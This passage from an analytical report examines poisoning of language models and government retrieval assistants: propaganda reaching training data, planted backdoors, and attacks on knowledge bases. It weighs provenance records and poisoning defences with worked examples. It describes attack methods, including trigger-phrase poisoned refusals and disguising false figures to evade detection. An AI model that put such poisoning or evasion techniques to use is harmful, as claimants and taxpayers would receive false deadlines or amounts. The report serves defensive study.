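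DFRLab could not establish whether any model had learned from these pages. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by supplying the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model continued it word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its material, so the researchers instead used an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost exactly.

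This is strong evidence that content from Russian state media reached a widely used model's weights. It doesn't show that the model would assert the claim when asked about it, especially after instruction tuning. A failure to reproduce text is also hard to interpret. DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce text from another Russian operation's site, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and concluded that archiving alone doesn't guarantee that a model takes in the text. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama may have trained on those pages without being able to reproduce them.

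DFRLab expects Pravda's pages to skew future models and cites the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor. That comparison seems too pessimistic, because Pravda's claims about Ukraine have no trigger and compete with much other reporting. Some developers also remove the network's pages before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing so.

### Press releases and paid visibility

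DFRLab also found that Llama had memorized commercial text. Public relations firms linked to Glassbridge, a Chinese influence operation, distribute press releases for paying customers. Given a company's name, Llama could reproduce the phone number and web address from that company's press release. The companies presumably gave their real details, so this was not an attack, but someone could pay to distribute a release with a false helpline number for a benefits office. DFRLab found no trace of Glassbridge's own news pages, because Common Crawl doesn't run the code that loads their text.

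Other companies sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or editing web text so that chatbots will retrieve and cite it when they search the web. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that offer it and cites an estimate of $1.01 billion for the 2025 market. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that some of the work consists of editing Wikipedia and forums such as Reddit and Quora. Clients will pay for the service, but the size of the market doesn't show that it changes many recommendations. If it does, a procurement officer who asks a chatbot to compare products might get a list that one of the vendors has influenced.

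Miller and his colleagues at Demos, a British think tank, examined how the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda outlet that poses as a human rights group, uses similar techniques. They tested five models on 50 of its claims. In 16.6 per cent of about 3,000 answers, the models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and in 52 per cent they rejected or debunked them. The researchers attribute the outlet's visibility partly to hundreds of technical details that make it look genuine to software. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model they tested and had offered it only to developers.

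### From exposure to harm

None of these studies traced harm to a changed answer. The closest attempt is the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, which estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey data on who gets news from chatbots by Ukraine's share of Google searches and other rough quantities. It covers only exposure, not how many people believed an answer or acted on it.

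Harm might be easier to trace at a benefits agency. If an assistant gave claimants a false waiver deadline, the agency could look for those who asked about a waiver and then never filed. It could do this only if it had kept the assistant's answers and knew that the deadline was planted.

### What silence from agencies means

None of these cases involves a government's own knowledge base or fine-tuning set. Researchers could audit consumer chatbots because anyone can question them, but they can't question SSA's internal assistant. The results from consumer products also may not apply to government systems. France's armed forces told NewsGuard that their customised version of Mistral's chatbot has no internet access, which would prevent Pravda's content from reaching it through live search. GenAI.mil offers web search, so its users' situation is more like the one tested in these audits.

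Even if no agency had ever reported a poisoned system, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. An incident becomes public only if several things happen:

P(reported | poisoned) = P(noticed) × P(recognised as deliberate | noticed) × P(disclosed | recognised)

Staff who find a false deadline may take it for a typing error and correct it without asking who wrote it. An agency that does suspect an attack may keep quiet to protect an investigation or avoid embarrassment. Suppose the three probabilities are 30, 20 and 30 per cent. Then the public would hear of only 1.8 per cent of poisonings, and if there had been ten, the chance of hearing about none would be

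(1 − 0.018)¹⁰ ≈ 83 per cent

Someone who initially thought ten poisonings exactly as likely as none should still put the chance of ten at about 45 per cent if no poisonings are reported. These probabilities are invented. An agency that logged every change to its documents and investigated every wrong answer would be much more likely to notice a poisoning, so a lack of reports from it would be stronger evidence that none had occurred. The calculation is not evidence that attacks are happening, since one would also expect no reports if nobody had tried.

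## What hashes, signatures and source records can prove

An agency can't tell that someone has changed its waiver policy unless it has a record of what the policy said before. Hashes, signatures, provenance logs and bills of materials provide such records. They can show where a document came from or whether it has changed, but not that it is true.

### Four records of one memo

Suppose the policy office issues a memo that gives the correct deadline for waiver requests. Before the memo enters the knowledge base, software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the whole file. Changing one digit of the deadline would produce an entirely different hash, so the software can check the memo later by computing the hash again:

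H(memo today) = H(memo when recorded)

If the two hashes match, the file is almost certainly the same, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern algorithm. But if an intruder can replace both the memo and the recorded hash, the new memo will pass the check. The agency therefore has to keep its list of hashes where people who edit the documents can't change it.

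A digital signature ties the file to a person or office. The policy office keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to sign the memo's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the key holder approved that exact file. If someone has hidden a sentence in the memo, as in the PhantomText attack, the office's signature covers the hidden sentence too.

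Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when. A provenance log is harder to falsify if software can only add entries to it and each entry depends on the one before:

entryₙ = H(entryₙ₋₁, changeₙ)

If an insider rewrites an old change, every later entry changes too, and anyone with an earlier copy of the log can see the difference. NSA adds that the person who makes each revision should sign it. It acknowledges that an agency may need to delete material that no longer applies, which is awkward in an append-only log. The agency could delete a withdrawn memo from the knowledge base but keep its hash and withdrawal date in the log.

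A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a benefits assistant, it might name the language model, the embedding model, any fine-tuning data and the document collections.

| Record | What it establishes | How a false waiver memo can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone recorded it | The memo was already false at that point |
| Signature | The key holder approved the file | An insider, or a thief with the key, signed it |
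| Provenance log | Where the file came from and who changed it | The log correctly records the false edit |
| Bill of materials | Which components went into the system | The list names the collection that contains the memo |

If a knowledge base accepts only memos that a known office has signed, it will reject an outsider's web page and a forger's altered copy, but it will accept a poisoned memo that an insider has signed. If the agency later discovers the memo, it can still search its records for everything else signed with the same key.

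### How the file was made

Software developers face a similar problem, because customers can't easily tell whether the program they install matches the code the developer reviewed. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of guidelines for addressing this. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on a food packet, and its own guidelines to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

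SLSA's Build Track covers the step that turns source code into a finished program, and it has three levels. From the second level up, a hosted build service produces an attestation, a signed statement about a file's origin and content that others can verify. The third level also requires the service to isolate each build from the others. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 and still current in mid-2026, added a Source Track for how people write, review and approve the code (SLSA, 2025).

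An agency would have to adapt these levels because they were written for software. The waiver memo would correspond to the source code, the searchable index to the finished program, and extraction, chunking and embedding to the build. A source attestation could then show that two people approved a change to the memo, and a build attestation could show that the index came only from approved memos. The build attestation matters because a hash of the memo does not protect its chunks. Someone with write access to the index could change the chunk about the deadline without altering the signed memo.

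Two-person approval is probably the most useful of these ideas against an insider. SLSA cites a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who used access to its code to redirect funds, and suggests that a second reviewer could have caught the change. A second policy writer who knows the waiver deadline would probably notice a false one in a short memo, but could more easily miss it in a long routine update to a manual.

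Malicious files can carry valid attestations. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, an open-source software project, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). They first proposed a change to the project, and its automated checks ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges. That code planted a file in a shared cache, which the release process later reused. During the release, the attackers' code copied a temporary credential from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations correctly named the project's repository and release process, so a customer who checked both would have accepted the packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the French AI company Mistral.

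TanStack's build service did not meet SLSA's third level. SLSA argues that a service at that level would have blocked this attack, because it would have isolated the cache and kept the signing credential out of reach. This seems right, but even a third-level service guarantees only that it processed its input faithfully, so it would still sign a program built from malicious code that reviewers had approved. Monitoring for packages published by failed runs is a simpler check that might have worked sooner. Both runs that published the packages failed, and SLSA estimates that this monitoring would have detected the attack within minutes.

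A document pipeline could have the same weakness. If one account both opens files from the public and signs the finished index, an attacker who uses a malicious file to take over that account can get a valid signature for anything.

### Training runs and signed models

Google (2023) proposed treating model training as a build. The dataset and training code are the inputs, the weights are the output, and the training service signs a record of the run. If a dataset later turned out to be bad, users could look up which models to retrain. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets.

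That work appears to be unfinished. The programme for an October 2026 conference held by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) includes a talk on AI models that "remain outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA". The abstract lists scattered records of where data came from, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and histories that someone could alter without leaving a trace. It is weak evidence about the whole industry, since it is only an abstract and the talk also presents a solution, but it fits what vendors disclose.

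Signing the finished model is further along. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common method on behalf of a group that included Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Version 1.0 of the specification was out by the start of 2026, according to OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026). An integrator can use a signature to confirm that the downloaded weights are the ones the vendor released. This exposes a lookalike model only if the integrator checks who signed it, since the lookalike's author can sign too. A signature does not protect against a pretraining backdoor, because the vendor unknowingly signs the backdoored weights.

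A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, proposed extending the method to datasets, with one signed file listing the hashes of a model, its data and its documentation. For the contractor's 20,000 fine-tuning examples, this would prove that the integrator trained on the set the contractor delivered and that the 200 bad records were already in it. This evidence would be more useful to the agency's lawyers than to its claimants.

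### Credentials attached to text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called a manifest, to a file. People usually embed manifests in pictures and video. Plain text was harder, and older C2PA guidance recommended storing the manifest separately for formats that could not hold one. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) is dated January 2026. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 defines three ways to put a manifest in text: as invisible characters, as a block of coded text in a comment or header, or as a tag in a web page.

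Loading a document into a knowledge base may remove these manifests. A manifest written in invisible characters persists when someone copies and pastes the text, but a loader that strips such characters to defeat hidden instructions would probably strip the manifest too. An extractor that keeps only the readable part of a web page would discard the tag. Chunking causes another problem, because a manifest describes the whole document and the model receives only a few paragraphs. The ingestion software should therefore verify the complete file before splitting it, then label every chunk with its source and signer.

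C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lets the manifest of an unpacked dataset list the compressed file it came from as an "ingredient", so that a developer can confirm the dataset derives from that file. A large model may consist of many files, each with its own manifest.

These credentials don't allow a reader to determine whether content is "true", according to a description quoted by NSA. A site in the Pravda network could sign every article it publishes, and the signatures would correctly identify the site. This would help a developer who had already decided to exclude Pravda. A missing manifest is weak evidence of anything as long as most genuine documents don't have one.

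### Lists of ingredients

Bills of materials for ordinary software are fairly mature. In July 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners updated the basic contents of these lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), the additions include a hash for each component and the list author's signature.

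The version for AI, often called an AIBOM, is less settled. In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a list of suggested contents (G7, 2026). It has seven groups of fields, covering topics such as models, datasets and security controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields, none of them mandatory. They find no broad agreement on what an AIBOM must contain, although the two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets.

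Even a complete AIBOM may not be detailed enough to reveal poisoning. Google Cloud asks whether an AIBOM should record the names of datasets or individual data points. An entry that names a Common Crawl release would be correct even if that release contained 250 planted comments.

Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing can be difficult for very large datasets and for collections of documents in a shared repository. If an office adds one memo to its shared folder, the hash of the whole folder changes, and the new hash doesn't show what changed or why. An agency can get around this for its own documents by hashing each one separately and signing the list of hashes. For data held by someone else, Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) offers compact fingerprints that let software estimate how similar two datasets are without having either. This could identify a model whose training data closely resembles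 a poisoned dataset, but only after someone has discovered that the dataset is poisoned.

Many of the largest vendors also treat their training data as a trade secret, so the fields for its origin will often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording each gap as a known unknown. This is sensible because a blank field could mean either that the vendor refused to answer or that nobody asked.

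They also acknowledge that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system that draws on outside sources while it runs. For GenAI.mil, the list could include "web search" but not the pages that tomorrow's searches will return. For a benefits assistant, a list made on Monday won't include a memo that someone uploads on Tuesday. An AIBOM seems most useful after an agency discovers a bad dataset and needs to find every system that used it.

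### Signed ingestion for a government knowledge base

Few researchers have applied these records to retrieval. Xu and colleagues classify four defences as mainly protecting the knowledge base. Two of them only trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it. The other two are D-RAG, which spreads control over provenance and access among several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which cryptographically links each answer to its evidence. A benefits agency could use these links to find claimants who received advice based on a bad memo.

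Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, designed a fuller system for government use. The first version of this single-author preprint, from April 2026, treats the knowledge base as a supply chain (a later version concentrates on altered numbers). The system works in five layers:

1. It checks each arriving document's hash and signature.
2. It gives the document's source a trust value, from 1.0 for the most authoritative to 0.1 for the least, and uses that value to rank search results.
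3. It compares new documents with the existing ones to find contradictions, unsupported claims and unusual numbers.
4. It cites the sources of the answer and monitors the use of sensitive or doubtful material.
5. It keeps a log that runs from the question to the response.

Patil estimates that comparing one new document with a million stored ones takes about 50 milliseconds. The lack of signatures on most government documents is a greater obstacle than computing time. The Government Publishing Office already signs Federal Register documents, and Patil proposes extending this to other agency publications in stages.

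### What trust weighting does to a search

Ordinary retrieval ranks chunks by similarity alone. RAGShield's second layer multiplies similarity by a power of the source's trust value:

score = similarity × trust^α

α controls how much trust counts. Suppose a claims representative asks about the waiver deadline. A public comment with the false ten-day deadline has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust value of 0.3, while the genuine regulation has a similarity of 0.62 and a trust value of 1.0.

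| α | Comment's score | Regulation's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.62 | Comment |
| 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.62 × 1.0 = 0.62 | Regulation |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.62 | Regulation |

With α = 1, no comment can score above 0.30, however good a match the attacker writes, because similarity never exceeds 1. Any regulation with a similarity above 0.30 will therefore rank above every comment.

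The same scoring can produce a wrong answer when someone asks, "What did commenters say about the waiver deadline?" The comments are the right source for this question, but they still can't score above 0.30. If the store holds five regulation chunks loosely related to waivers, those may fill all five places, and the model will answer from text that contains no comments and might report that nobody commented. An agency could set α to 0 for such questions or search the comments separately, but the software would first have to identify those questions.

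Trust weighting also doesn't change how comments rank against each other, because it multiplies the similarity of genuine and planted comments alike by 0.3. A tool that only summarises comments therefore gets the same ranking with or without the weighting.

A source's type is only a rough guide to whether a particular sentence in it is reliable. When an agency issues a final rule, it usually publishes a summary of the public comments alongside it, so a false claim from a comment can reappear in a signed Federal Register document with a trust value of 1.0. A regulation's signature also remains valid after the regulation is withdrawn.

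### How the first version performed

Patil tested the system on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 queries. The table shows the attack success rate with no defence, with signature checks alone, and with the full system.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forger | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
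| Trigger-word attack, based on *Phantom* | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

Signature checks stopped every attack by people without a valid key and none by people who had one. This is almost true by definition, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal a key or trick an office into signing something. Patil simulated the signatures with a method that uses the same secret key to create and check them. In a real deployment, an agency would need to issue key pairs to many offices, protect them and cancel stolen ones.

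The attack was also weak even without a defence, succeeding 8 to 13 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for PoisonedRAG on questions from the same collection. The difference is probably due in part to Patil having fewer attack documents than questions. A defence that completely stops a weak attack may still let a stronger one through.

The full system stopped the insiders because of its third layer, which compares new documents with existing ones. That layer also cut the success rate of all five attacks to zero when Patil ran it without signatures, so these results don't show that signatures added any protection. RobustRAG, an existing defence that answers from each passage separately and then takes a majority vote, held four of the attackers to a success rate of zero and the outsider to 0.5 per cent. Patil concludes that RAGShield outperformed RobustRAG against insiders, but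 in the preprint's results no insider attack succeeded against either defence. Patil also wrote simplified versions of the rival defences for the test and acknowledges that the real ones might perform differently.

Patil added ten examples of harm that poisoned text could do, including an assistant giving the monthly Supplemental Security Income rate as $993 instead of $943. The examples show what is at stake for claimants, but Patil assessed them without running an automated test on a deployed model.

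The system failed when an insider edited documents already in the store. Patil changed one number in each of 20 passages, for example 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded on 17.5 per cent of the queries. The third layer examines only new documents and treats the existing ones as sound. Patil suggests recording a hash of every document at deployment, requiring a new attestation for every change, and periodically comparing the store with authoritative sources. The hash would reveal a direct change to the index, but not an insider's edit to the waiver memo made through the normal approval process, because the system would record a new hash for the new version.

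Poison that was already present when the system started caused a related failure. With 1 or 2 per cent of the store poisoned, no attack succeeded. At 5 per cent the success rate was 5.7 per cent, and from 10 to 20 per cent it stayed at 12.9 per cent. The document counts and error margins imply a smaller test of about 225 passages and 70 queries, so 5.7 per cent would be only four successes, with a margin of 2.2 to 13.8 per cent. These figures do not establish 5 per cent as a safe limit, but the general problem is real, because an agency that signs its entire existing collection on the first day also signs any false memo already in it.

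### Does partial coverage reduce risk in proportion?

No agency could sign all its documents at once, so it matters how much protection a partly signed collection gives. Patil claims that the benefit grows steadily with coverage:

success with the defence ≤ (1 − p) × success without it

Here p is the share of documents with an attestation. If an attack succeeds half the time without the defence, signing 90 per cent of the documents should reduce its success rate to at most 5 per cent.

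The formula wrongly treats the share of genuine documents that are signed as the chance that the system rejects the attacker's document. Suppose a store holds 10,000 documents, 9,000 of them signed, and the agency still accepts unsigned ones because it needs the other 1,000. An attacker submits one unsigned memo with the false waiver deadline. If the system ranks all accepted documents equally, the memo competes with the same genuine chunks as it did before any were signed. The attack still succeeds half the time, ten times as often as the formula gives.

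The formula can fail even if rejection is random. Suppose each planted document has a 90 per cent chance of rejection, the attacker submits five, and any one of them is enough to change the answer. Without the defence, the attack always succeeds, so the formula allows a 10 per cent success rate. The chance that at least one document gets in is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

Trust weighting can lower the ranking of an unsigned planted memo, but it lowers the agency's own unsigned memos just as much. An unsigned memo with a similarity of 0.80 and a trust value of 0.1 scores only 0.08 when α is 1, so almost any signed chunk will outrank it. If the agency raises the trust value of unsigned memos so that staff can find its own again, the planted memo will also rank higher.

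The share of signed documents in the whole store can therefore be a misleading measure of safety for any one question. In the table below, the waiver memos make up 1 per cent of the store, and the attacker is an outsider who cannot get a signature.

| What the agency does | Share signed | Success allowed by the formula | Actual success on waiver questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything except the waiver memos and still accepts unsigned documents on equal terms | 99% | 1% of the undefended rate | Same as the undefended rate |
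| Signs only the waiver memos and answers waiver questions from those alone | 1% | 99% of the undefended rate | Zero |

An agency that can sign only a few documents at first would do better to start with those that set deadlines and payment amounts, and to answer questions on those subjects using only signed documents.

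## Detecting poison when the source is valid

Suppose an editor at the Internal Revenue Service changes the standard deduction for a single filer on a tax guidance page from $15,000 to $15,500. The editor has permission to make the change, and a colleague approves it without checking the figure. The new page has a valid signature, and the log correctly records who edited it. A single filer in the 22 per cent bracket who relies on the page will underpay by $110.

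Those records look the same as they would for a lawful update, so a defence has to examine the content and compare it with something else, such as the other retrieved passages, the model's own knowledge or the same figure in another publication.

### Removing the passage that doesn't fit

Some defences use embeddings to find retrieved passages that look out of place. TrustRAG groups the passages into clusters and can also have a language model judge them. RAGDefender, in the simplified form that Patil tested, drops passages that lie far from the centre of the retrieved set. But embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so a planted passage on the same subject lies close to the genuine ones. In Patil's first set of tests, RAGDefender reduced the insider's success rate only from 8.0 to 7.5 per cent.

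*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) combines clustering with two other filters. The system first re-embeds the retrieved passages with a different model and keeps the largest cluster. It then removes passages whose opening words repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's do. Finally, a language model answers the question without using the passages, and the system drops any that strongly contradict that answer. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions when the system retrieved 50 passages.

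| Filters in use | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Clustering | 33% |
| Repeated question | 4% |
| Model's own knowledge | 68% |
| Clustering and repeated question | 3% |
| All three | 9% |

Most of the improvement came from the filter for repeated questions, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the opening. When the researchers did this, the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time against the first two filters, compared with 45 per cent when there was no defence. Adding the third filter cut the success rate to 15 per cent but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

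Clustering also needs many passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time. An assistant that normally gives its model five passages would therefore have to retrieve many more before filtering.

The third filter can only assess claims about subjects covered in the model's training data. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it with ten questions about events after that data ended, and it kept every passage because it couldn't assess any of them. It would probably also keep passages about a waiver deadline that appears only in internal memos. The filter makes an exception for passages with evidence of a legitimate update. An attacker could exploit this exception by presenting the false figure as new, as CorruptRAG does.

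Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, tried to detect a passage's factual claim instead of its subject. They put the question through a second model, first alone and then with each passage, and measured how the passage changed the model's internal state. Leaving out some steps that reduce noise, the calculation is

δᵢ = h(question, passageᵢ) − h(question)
zᵢ = δᵢ − average of all the δ values

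Here h is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal state. Subtracting the average removes what the passages have in common, which is mostly their subject. The system then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the z values. A few extreme values can't move this point far. The system scores each passage by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, and passes on at most half of the passages.

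Quan and colleagues compared this defence with others on three question sets, using three language models and three kinds of attack. One of the ten retrieved passages was poisoned.

| Defence | Range of attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 24–65% |
| TrustRAG | 7–27% |
| RobustRAG | 3–40% |
| RAGSentinel | 3–11% |

Filtering also removed useful text. With Llama 3.1 and no attack, the defence lowered accuracy on MS-MARCO from 86 per cent to 72 per cent. The defence depends on most of the passages being clean. Once four or five of the ten were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

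Quan and colleagues prove that the method removes every poisoned passage under certain conditions. One is that poisoned passages differ enough from genuine ones in the second model's internal state, and the researchers acknowledge that some false passages may not. Their attacks planted whole passages, whereas a genuine tax page with one changed figure might not differ enough to be detected.

### Answering from each passage separately

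RobustRAG's majority vote counts one answer from each passage. Suppose five passages all give the standard deduction:

| Altered passages | Votes for $15,000 | Votes for $15,500 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | $15,500 |

This assumes the model reads every passage correctly. Suppose instead that it finds the figure in each genuine passage 90 per cent of the time and otherwise gives no answer. Suppose also that it always finds the false figure in an altered passage. With two altered passages, the correct answer wins only if the model finds the figure in all three genuine ones, which happens 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the time. It ties about 24 per cent of the time and loses about 3 per cent.

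The vote counts only passages that mention the deduction. If only one of the five gives the figure and the editor has changed it to $15,500, the false figure wins because there are no other votes. Voting can therefore protect a figure that many pages repeat, but not a waiver deadline that appears in a single memo.

This protection works only if the model sees each passage alone. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies vote, but gave all three the same set of passages. The attack succeeded 13 per cent of the time when a fifth of the passages were poisoned and 42 per cent when two-fifths were. In the example above, two altered passages out of five would have been outvoted if the model had answered from each passage separately. The models' agreement also did not indicate accuracy, since it reached 96 per cent in a test where nearly 99 per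 cent of attacks succeeded.

TriShieldRAG also screened documents on arrival and ranked retrieved passages by trust. Together, the three layers cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79 to 1 per cent. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the copied question from the start of each planted document and added a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested got past the screening. The modified attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the defence and 56 per cent without it. The other two layers did not help because they relied on the same poisoned passages.

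Answering from each passage separately works less well when a question requires facts from several passages. In Quan's tests on HotpotQA, which contains many such questions, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 71–76 per cent to 55–57 per cent when there was no attack. RobustRAG is also slow. In a small retest by Bin Munir and colleagues, it was about as effective as TRIS with better settings, but it called the language model 31 to 36 times per question.

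### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

After someone notices a bad answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to trace it to the documents that caused it. If a taxpayer complained about the $15,500 figure, the IRS could use this kind of tool to find the altered page and any others with the same error, but it would not protect taxpayers who had already filed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for poison before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each word in a passage pushes the model towards starting an answer:

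influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of one token, x is the whole input, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of that phrase. TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage and looks for any that recur across several passages. It then repeats the measurement with those words in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

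With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88 per cent of poisoned sets of passages and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean ones. If 10 of 10,000 questions put to an assistant retrieved poisoned passages, TRACE would flag about 9 of them and falsely flag about 1,300 others. Only about one alarm in 150 would be real, so staff would probably start ignoring the alarms. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend TRACE only as a first screen.

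The false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, although this test used only 17 questions. Tax guidance often repeats the same figure across publications, so the IRS could expect many such alarms.

TRACE would probably miss the edited deduction, because it looks for a planted answer that recurs across several documents. Chen and colleagues exclude single-document attacks from their detection claims. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an agency that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

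### Comparing the figures themselves

The first version of Patil's RAGShield claimed to detect a change from $15,000 to $15,500 because the edit moves a document's embedding away from those of other documents on the subject. The revised preprint reverses this claim. Patil compared the embeddings of 174 pairs of passages that differed only in an altered figure and found a mean similarity of about 0.999. The embeddings barely change because the subject stays the same.

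The first version's settings already gave reason to doubt that it would catch an altered copy of a genuine page. It flagged a new document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an authoritative one was between 0.55 and 0.92, so a copy with a similarity of 0.999 was too close to its original to be flagged against it. Another check counted existing documents with a similarity of at least 0.75 as support for the new one, so the genuine tax page would have counted as support for its altered copy.

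The revised system compares the figures directly. It uses hand-written patterns to find amounts and percentages in each document and work out what they refer to. It stores the results and their sources in a registry, with entries such as "standard deduction, single filer, $15,000". When a search returns a passage, the system checks the passage's figures against those from other sources. If they disagree, it substitutes the most trusted passage that contains the agreed figure. Patil estimates that this adds about 8 milliseconds per question.

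Patil tested the system on 2,742 passages of real IRS text. It caught all 430 attacks, while embedding-based defences let 82 per cent through. This is good evidence that comparing figures can reveal changes that those defences miss.

The comparison is less fair to RobustRAG, which Patil reimplemented as one of the embedding-based defences. The original RobustRAG compares answers drawn from separate passages, so it could detect a disagreement between $15,000 and $15,500. The experiment supports the criticism of embeddings, but it doesn't show that the registry works better than a vote among those answers.

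### Limits of the registry

Patil wrote both the defence and the program that generated the attacks, and the attacks covered only facts that the registry could compare. The IRS text contained 199 facts with figures, of which 86 appeared in two or more passages. Each of the 430 attacks altered one of those 86. The perfect score doesn't apply to the other 113 facts, or 57 per cent, because they appeared in only one passage and there was no second passage to contradict a false figure.

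The registry also depends on the software reading each figure correctly. On a test set of 25 claims, 83.3 per cent of the extracted figures were right. With so few claims, one different result would change this by about 4 percentage points, but even a modest error rate could produce many errors in a large collection. If the software attaches a married couple's deduction to a single person, it may report a conflict between two correct pages. Patil tested for false alarms only on non-government text, which probably contains fewer figures that differ by year or filing status.

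An attacker who knows the patterns can disguise a false figure to avoid them. Patil tried seven disguises. Three worked every time, which were spelling the number out, giving it as a percentage of another amount, and abbreviating it, as in "$15.5K". The other four never worked, including splitting the claim across sentences and using lookalike digits. A language model could read all three of the successful disguises. Patil suggests using one to extract the figures, though an attacker could then try to mislead that model too.

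In a small end-to-end test, a language model given altered passages answered none of eight questions correctly without the registry and seven with it. The registry missed a false Medicare premium because one source gave the amount as $185 and another as $185.00. This fault is easy to fix, but it shows how heavily the registry relies on patterns written for one kind of document. An agency protecting waiver deadlines would need patterns for periods of time, their starting dates and their exceptions.

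Patil also tested the system with errors in the registry's sources. The system assumes that most sources are correct, yet it had a detection rate of 83.3 per cent when all three sources were correct and 87.5 per cent when two were poisoned. The rate fell to 45.8 per cent when all three were poisoned. One possible explanation for the 87.5 per cent result is that a conflict between sources still reveals an error, even when the majority supports the false figure. If so, the system could detect a conflict without being able to choose the right answer, and an automatic replacement could put the false figure into a correct passage.

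Lawful changes create a similar problem. When the IRS announces next year's standard deduction, the first page with the new amount will differ from every older page. Patil deals with this by adding a calendar of expected changes, which for many tax figures fall in October or November. The registry sends changes at other times to a person for review. This review would have been useful in July 2025, when Congress raised that year's deduction for single filers from $15,000 to $15,750. The reviewer would have had to approve the correct figure while most older pages still contradicted it.

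An attacker can also time a false change for when a real one is due. Each registry entry should therefore include the tax year, so that the software doesn't compare this year's deduction with last year's. For figures that affect many people, the agency could also require a match with the law or official notice that set the amount, because other pages may agree only because they copied the same mistake.

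### Checking training data and finished models

A contractor's fine-tuning examples can also contain poison even when their source is valid. Reading a random sample is a poor way to find the 200 polite refusals in the earlier example, because each looks reasonable alone. Software could instead search the whole set for phrases that nearly always lead to the same kind of answer.

Suppose 5 per cent of the contractor's 20,000 records end in a refusal. If a form number had no connection with refusals, about 10 of the 200 records that mention it would end in one. In the poisoned set, all 200 do. Even with only six such records, the chance that all of them would be refusals is

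0.05⁶ ≈ 0.000000016

A check of 10,000 phrases that each appeared six times would produce about 0.00016 false matches of this kind on average. Real records would produce more, since some forms concern requests that the agency usually denies. A policy specialist would have to examine the strongest matches, but this would take far less time than reading 20,000 records.

This search works best when the trigger is a single phrase. An attacker could evade it by using a combination of common words as the trigger, or by adding examples in which the form number leads to a normal answer. It would also miss poison that spreads a slight preference across thousands of ordinary replies, as Draganov's AI judge mostly did.

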